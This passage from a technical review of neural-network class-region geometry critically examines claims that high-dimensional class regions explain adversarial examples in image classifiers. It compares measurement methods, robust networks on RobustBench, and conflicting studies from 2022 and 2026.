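| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The test error was 8.87% with standard training and 8.44% with altered noise. A network of the same type can therefore classify photographs just as well with almost no confident region around the noise images. This experiment is the clearest sign in this section that a large part of the confident region is a by-product of standard training. The remedy is local, however, since confidence did not change on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

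Jacobsen and colleagues trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a few features are enough for this, there is no further reward for using others that also distinguish the classes. If fur texture identifies every cat in the training set, for example, the animal's shape can vary without affecting the output.

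They demonstrated this on points from two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. An invertible network learned to tell the spheres apart with 100% accuracy. But they found flat two-dimensional sections in which they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one left unused, did not have this weakness in the same sections. The unused numbers contained information about the label, but the loss did not require the network to use it. They proposed penalising the network whenever a second classifier can predict the label from the unused numbers.

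### Trouble near the photographs

Salvatore and colleagues reject lack of training data as a complete explanation, citing Stutz and colleagues (2019), who found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself. If lack of data were the whole explanation, class regions would be strange only far from photographs.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs that their networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In the standard network, people could see the changes only after more than 50 directions.

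A linear classifier could not produce this result. Nine flat boundaries separate one class from the other nine, and their perpendiculars span at most nine dimensions, so after nine steps the search would find no further direction that leads to a boundary. The boundary of a real network must therefore curve around the photographs, and a half-space is too simple a model close to them. The result also contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. However, it covers only 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the search chose the directions in which the boundary was closest.

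Training can also make a class region too large near the photographs. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that robust networks, which are trained to ignore small changes, are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that alter what the picture shows but not the network's answer. Such a network's class region extends past the point where people would change the label. However, Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions for robust networks when they searched from static.

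Reznik and colleagues tested images that look much more like photographs than static does. They used the BigGAN image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

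Part of this contrast follows from the design. The two networks always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and their average agreement with people has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

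The pictures blend two classes and may look unnatural, so they are not quite photographs. Still, people classified them consistently, and noise played no part in the disagreement between people and the networks. The networks' class regions differ from the human ones even on recognisable images, and training on noise would probably not remove this difference.

### Measuring both sides the same way

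The remaining cause of the gap is that researchers often measure the two sets with different methods. The method that gives photographs an effective dimension of 4.5 cannot give more than about 34 for any 5,000 images. The figure of 3,000 for a class region comes from the angle the region spans as seen from a starting photograph, and that method has no such limit.

The measures used for regions can also be applied to photographs. Seen from a starting image, 5,000 photographs are 5,000 directions, and their squared Gaussian width is at most 2 ln 5,000, or about 17. The slicing method gives 0 for any finite collection of images, even static, so its result doesn't depend on whether the photographs show cats.

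A fairer comparison would use sets of the same kind. If we let every pixel value of a cat photograph vary by up to 8/255, the photograph becomes a small cube that is as wide, on average over all directions, as a ball with a radius of 1.39. From a starting image 10 units away, the cube's squared width is D × (1.39/10)², or about 60. For 5,000 such cubes, all at least 10 units away, the squared width is at most about 140. The network's 3,000 is still 20 to 50 times as large, rather than several hundred times.

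Even this probably understates the human side, since people can recognise a cat in far more images than slightly altered copies of 5,000 photographs.

Counting images also allows the data and the class regions to be measured in the same way. Each freely varying pixel multiplies the number of images by 256. The 10^5,180 plausible greyscale pictures that Guth and colleagues estimated at 64 by 64 pixels correspond to about 2,150 free pixels out of 4,096. If a ten-class network assigns each of the 10^9,860 possible images to its most likely class, the largest class contains at least a tenth of them, or 10^9,859, which corresponds to more than 4,095 free pixels.

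| Yardstick | Photographs | Network's region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dimension | 0 for a finite set | 3,072 |
| Squared width of directions | at most 17 for 5,000 images | about 3,000 |
| Same, with changes of up to 8/255 | about 60 to 140 | about 3,000 |
| Free pixel values, out of 4,096 | about 2,150 for all plausible pictures | over 4,095 for the largest region |

By the last measure, the gap is only a factor of two, because the count includes every faint variation in texture and camera noise, which the participation ratio almost ignores. The numbers of images still differ by a factor of about 10^4,679. The gap can therefore be described as exponential in the number of images or modest in the number of free values.

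A better experiment would also hold the search constant. Two searches for images of a cat could start from the same photographs, cover the same slices, and keep pixel values between 0 and 1. One would use the network's confidence, and the other would use the judgments of people who could also answer "none of these". Thousands of human judgments in each slice would be expensive, but a cheaper version would have people label only the images the network's search finds. The share they call cats at each slice dimension would show how much of the network's region people accept.

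## What the gap shows about adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues measured class regions to explain adversarial examples. In their view, a network's region for "cat" is so much larger than the set of images people would call cats that it passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog. They call this mismatch *exponential misalignment* and consider it the fundamental reason adversarial examples exist. Their measurements do not test the assumptions about the regions' size and shape on which this explanation depends.

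### From dimension to adversarial examples

The argument has five steps:

1. The photographs of one class have a dimension of about 20.
2. The region that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to the class has a dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072.
3. The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.
4. The network therefore accepts exponentially many images as members of the class that people would reject.
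5. A region this large comes close to every point of pixel space, so a small change can move any image into it.

Counting images is the easiest way to see the third step. If an image can take two distinguishable values along each free direction, 20 directions give about a million images and 3,060 directions give about 10^921.

Salvatore and colleagues predict from this that networks more resistant to adversarial attacks should have class regions of lower dimension, and that a random image should lie further from a region of lower dimension. They also conclude that no network will be robust until the dimensions of its regions match those of human concepts.

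### The ellipsoid model

They illustrate the link between dimension and distance with a simple model. The class region is a solid ellipsoid with d semi-axes, r₁ to r_d, and no thickness in the other D − d directions. Its centre is a random point of the pixel cube, and the image under attack is another random point. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the squared gap along the D − d flat directions averages (D − d)/6. Along the other d directions the gap is typically √(d/6), but the ellipsoid covers part of it. If R is the root mean square of the semi-axes, the expected squared distance is about

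(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

When the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance falls from about 509 at d = 20 to 50 at d = 2,772. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images of static is 512.

The second term matters a great deal, however. At d = 3,060 it vanishes only if R is at least 22.6, and an ellipsoid that large does not fit in the cube. To fit, its half-width along each pixel axis must be at most 1/2. The squares of these half-widths add up to the sum of the squared semi-axes, so that sum is at most D/4, or 768, which limits R to about 0.5 when d is close to D. The table compares the two cases.

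| Dimension d | Squared distance, wide ellipsoid | Squared distance, largest ellipsoid inside the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 509 |
| 250 | 470 | 492 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 490 |
| 2,772 | 50 | 490 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 490 |

For ellipsoids that fit inside the cube, a higher dimension hardly reduces the distance.

A class region could instead be the part of a huge ellipsoid that lies within the cube. But a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 22.6 around a random centre contains about half of the cube. The model thus predicts small distances only if we assume that the region takes up a large share of pixel space, which a high dimension does not guarantee.

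Inferring volume from dimension has the same weakness. Suppose we can tell two images apart only if they differ by at least 0.1 along some direction. A box with 3,060 sides of length 0.1 contains one distinguishable image, while a box with 20 sides of length 10 contains about 10^40.

The samples of the class regions do not settle the question. They have a variance of about 0.1 in every direction, as would a solid ball of radius 17.5, which could hold nearly the whole cube. But tiny specks scattered through the cube would give the same variance, as explained earlier.

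The nearness of the regions does not depend on the model, though. Salvatore and colleagues found directly that a search starting from static needs only a very small change to reach an image that a standard network confidently assigns to any chosen class. The explanation of adversarial examples requires only this nearness, so it does not rely on the claim about exponentially many images.

### Networks that resist attack

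The evidence for the two predictions comes from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is the share of test photographs a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks, one with standard training and 17 trained to resist attacks. They left out networks that hide their gradients because these would have made the search for samples much slower.

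Both predictions held. The participation ratio (PR) of the samples, averaged over the ten classes, fell from about 3,060 to about 250 as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from static to the region rose from nearly zero to about 600. Salvatore and colleagues found the same two trends in 13 ImageNet networks, all of which had at least 70% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

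Samples from robust networks also resembled photographs more closely in how their power was distributed across spatial frequencies. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so coarse patterns have much more power than fine ones. Samples from standard networks had equal power at all frequencies, as static does, and those from robust networks fell between static and photographs. But even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

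Recognisable animals appeared only in regions with a low PR. A network with 60.04% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, from regions with PRs of 307 and 289, while a network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its regions all had PRs above 1,000. The second network is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires matching dimensions. Its robust accuracy was well above the standard network's 0%, yet its region for "frog" was almost as high-dimensional as a standard network's. Much of the robustness gained so far can therefore come before the PR falls far.

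Adversarial examples are still an unsolved problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a WideResNet as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 75.28% robust accuracy, so attackers can change its answer on almost a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

This remaining weakness is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident regions are close to everything. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of about 3. In the most robust networks, the 90% regions were about 200 times further away in squared distance, and only slightly closer when the search began from photographs. Both figures can be correct because an attacker does not need 90% confidence, only for some wrong class to overtake the right one. Gradient ascent also gives only an upper bound on the distance, and a few images may be much closer than the average.

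### What people would accept

The argument also treats photographs as the full set of images that people would assign to a class. People would accept many other images, such as a photograph with a little noise added, and the previous section showed that this larger set has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense.

This has a limited effect on the PR. Pixel values in a CIFAR-10 class have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. With a PR of 10, the squared eigenvalues add up to 192²/10, or about 3,690. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to each eigenvalue. The total variance becomes 223, the sum of squares rises by only about 4, and the new PR is 223²/3,690, or about 13. Mild but visible noise therefore leaves almost all of the gap in place.

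The two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) is more sensitive to the same noise. The noise adds about 61 to the squared distance between any two images, so the distances to an image's first and second neighbours become more similar, which raises the estimate.

More drastic changes can raise the PR as well. Suppose we paste a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, at its original 32 by 32 pixels, into the middle of a 224 by 224 image of static. A person asked to find the animal would still pick out the cat. The static contributes a variance of 12,288 spread evenly over 147,456 directions, while the photograph contributes only 192. The PR of all such images is

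(12,288 + 192)² / (1,024 + 3,690) ≈ 33,000

This is a quarter of the 130,000 that Salvatore and colleagues report for a standard ImageNet network, and over 1,600 times the PR of 20 for ImageNet photographs. So a human class can have a very high PR if we choose the images to make it high. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the network accepts static with no cat in it, which people would not, but the PR does not measure which images each accepts.

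People's categories may also lie closer together than the argument assumes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes experiments that used a robust network to guide small changes to pictures. These changes strongly altered which category people saw, disrupting about 90% of their judgments in one condition. Changes guided by a standard network did not have this effect. An arbitrary picture seems to have nearby pictures that people place in a completely different category, but it remains open whether every picture has such neighbours for every category. If so, networks and people would differ only in degree in how close their images are to the regions of other classes.

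### Distance travelled and confidence

The PR of the samples depends heavily on how far the search moves from static, so the two predictions are not independent tests. In a simple model, the search moves each image of static part of the way towards a photograph-like image drawn from a set with a PR of 10. If it goes a quarter of the way, the squared distance moved is about 28 and the PR is about 1,090. If it goes halfway, the squared distance is about 112 and the PR is about 54. The PR falls in this model because the original static fades, and the model includes no assumption about the size of the class region.

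A network is robust if small changes to an image don't take it into the region of another class. Finding that the class regions of robust networks lie further away, even when measured from static, is therefore close to restating that the networks are robust, and it would have been more surprising if the distance had not increased.

Part of the measured trend may also reflect how confident the networks are rather than how they divide pixel space. Robust networks typically give photographs a confidence of only 60–70%, so a 90% threshold is far stricter for them than for standard networks. If we divide all of a network's scores by 2, the highest score stays the highest, so the labels and the true robust accuracy don't change. But with two classes, an image now needs an original confidence of 98.8% to reach 90%. The 90% region shrinks, the search has to travel further, and the PR will probably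 fall. Rescaling each network's scores so that all of them give photographs the same average confidence would remove this effect.

### Older geometric explanations

The idea that high dimension causes adversarial examples is older than the measurements of class regions. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attributed adversarial examples to the difference between the dimension of pixel space and that of the data. If photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, thousands of directions lead off it, and an attacker can use any of them.

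Salvatore and colleagues reply that neither of these dimensions can explain why one network is more robust than another. All 18 networks take 3,072 pixel values as input and learned to classify the same kind of photographs, while their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70%. Only a property of the network can vary with robust accuracy, and the dimension of the class region is such a property. The reply is a sound objection to any theory that uses only the data and the size of pixel space. But many other properties also vary between networks, including the distance from photographs to the boundary between classes.

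In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task whose classes are known exactly. A network must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

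They also proved that this is unavoidable once there are any appreciable errors. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The bound holds however the errors are arranged. The arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else is a cap around one pole, and in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

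The spheres are a useful test of the dimension argument because the gap is only one dimension, between the inner sphere's 499 and the 500 of a network's region for it. Adversarial examples still appear, and they lie on the data manifold.

In a simpler network from the same study, the region for the inner sphere is a solid ellipsoid, which is free of errors if every semi-axis is between 1 and 1.3. After training on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 semi-axes were in this range and there were no adversarial examples. After training on a million points, more than half were outside it, and adversarial examples existed even though the estimated error rate was only about 10^−20. Both regions are 500-dimensional ellipsoids, so the difference in robustness comes from the lengths of their axes. Salvatore and colleagues argue only that matching dimensions are necessary for robustness. This example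 is consistent with that, but it shows that adversarial examples can also occur when the dimensions match.

Real photographs do not cover a sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry rather than as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. It adds that a robust classifier may exist even if current algorithms cannot find it.

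Theorems of this kind require each class to be spread fairly evenly over the pixel cube. The classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured take up such tiny volumes that one theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it gives no information. A robust classifier can exist only if classes are confined to tiny volumes.

To measure how resolution affects attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, with and without defences, on the same pictures at several sizes and found the smallest changes that fooled each network on 90% of the images. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel value for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for pictures made by image generators. For the food pictures, the typical change fell from about 4.5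 brightness levels out of 255 to about 1.9.

The result fits the dimension argument in one respect, since attacks became harder to see when the number of pixel values grew 39-fold and the content of the pictures stayed the same. But the theorems suggest that the boundary stays at a fixed distance, in which case the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of pixel values shows that the distance an attacker had to move the image grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the photographs or the design of neural networks.

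### Correlation and cause

A correlation across 18 networks cannot tell us whether lower-dimensional regions make a network robust. Training against attacks could produce both.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest how. A network's input gradient is the direction of pixel change that alters its output fastest. In robust networks, these gradients often look like meaningful parts of a picture. They explain this by *off-manifold robustness*, meaning that a network is less sensitive to changes that lead away from the photographs than to those that lead from one plausible photograph to another. They prove that the gradients of such a network lie approximately along the data manifold, and they confirm the pattern in networks trained in three different ways, only one of which used adversarial examples.

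Searches for samples of a class region follow these gradients. If the gradients point along a few photograph-like directions, searches that start from many images of static will end in similar places, and the samples will have a low PR and may look like animals. Insensitivity to unnatural changes would then explain the robustness, the low PR and the recognisable samples. This is a conjecture, because the theory describes gradients near photographs and the searches start far from them. Srinivas and Bordt find that too much robustness harms accuracy and alignment with human perception.

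Paiton and colleagues found the boundary near photographs along at least 50 perpendicular directions in both a standard network and a robust one. In the robust network the boundary was further away and flatter, and people could see the changes needed to reach it from about the 20th direction on. Training against attacks therefore moved the boundary outwards without removing the many directions that lead to it. The training method affected the boundary much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

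To test whether the dimension causes robustness or only correlates with it, researchers would have to change the dimension by some other means and see whether robustness changes too. One option is the training on altered noise that Hein and colleagues used, which almost eliminates confident regions near noise without changing the network's confidence on photographs. A network trained this way should have a low PR when the search starts from static. If attacks on photographs still succeeded as often as before, the PR measured from static could not be what makes networks robust.

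### Two studies with opposite results

In 2022, Fort and colleagues concluded that more accurate and more robust networks have higher-dimensional class regions, but in 2026, Salvatore and colleagues concluded that more robust networks have lower-dimensional ones. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier one. The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

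| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Trained without defences against attack | 17 of 18 trained to resist attack |
| Kind of robustness | Random noise and 15 kinds of corruption | Worst-case changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value |
| Usual confidence threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Search starts from | A photograph of another class | Random static |
| Search can reach | One random slice of pixel space | The whole pixel cube |
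| Measure of dimension | D minus the cutting dimension | PR and 2NN |

The most important difference is probably the kind of robustness. The random noise in the 2022 tests had a standard deviation of 0.05, which moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8 in pixel space, while an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can move it by at most 1.74. But the noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, so its component along any one of them is typically only 0.05. An attacker can concentrate nearly the whole change in the direction that most affects the network's output. A network can therefore tolerate noise well and still fail under almost every attack, as standard networks do.

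The two correlations also come from different groups of networks. The 2022 group varies mainly in width, while the 2026 group includes the much larger change from standard to adversarial training. Both trends could be real if regions grow as ordinary training improves and shrink when training penalises sensitivity to small input changes.

Lower accuracy on unaltered photographs does not explain why robust networks have smaller regions, although that explanation would match the 2022 trend. In *VanillaBench*, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a typical accuracy of about 94%, compared with about 87% for robust networks as a whole. Among networks trained to resist attack, accuracy and robustness tend to rise together, so the regions probably shrink as accuracy improves.

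For the ensembles that broke the 2022 trend, it probably takes a larger change to an image to make most members agree on a wrong class. Training a single network against attacks may have a similar effect.

Measuring the same networks with both methods would show how much of the conflict comes from the methods. The static search would probably not distinguish between the 2022 networks, because the samples from standard networks are barely altered static. Slicing the 18 networks from 2026 would be more informative. If their cutting dimensions rose steadily with robust accuracy, the link between robustness and smaller regions would no longer depend on starting from static. If the dimensions stayed below about 72, as in standard networks, the fall in PR from 3,060 to 250 would mainly reflect where the search from static ends up.
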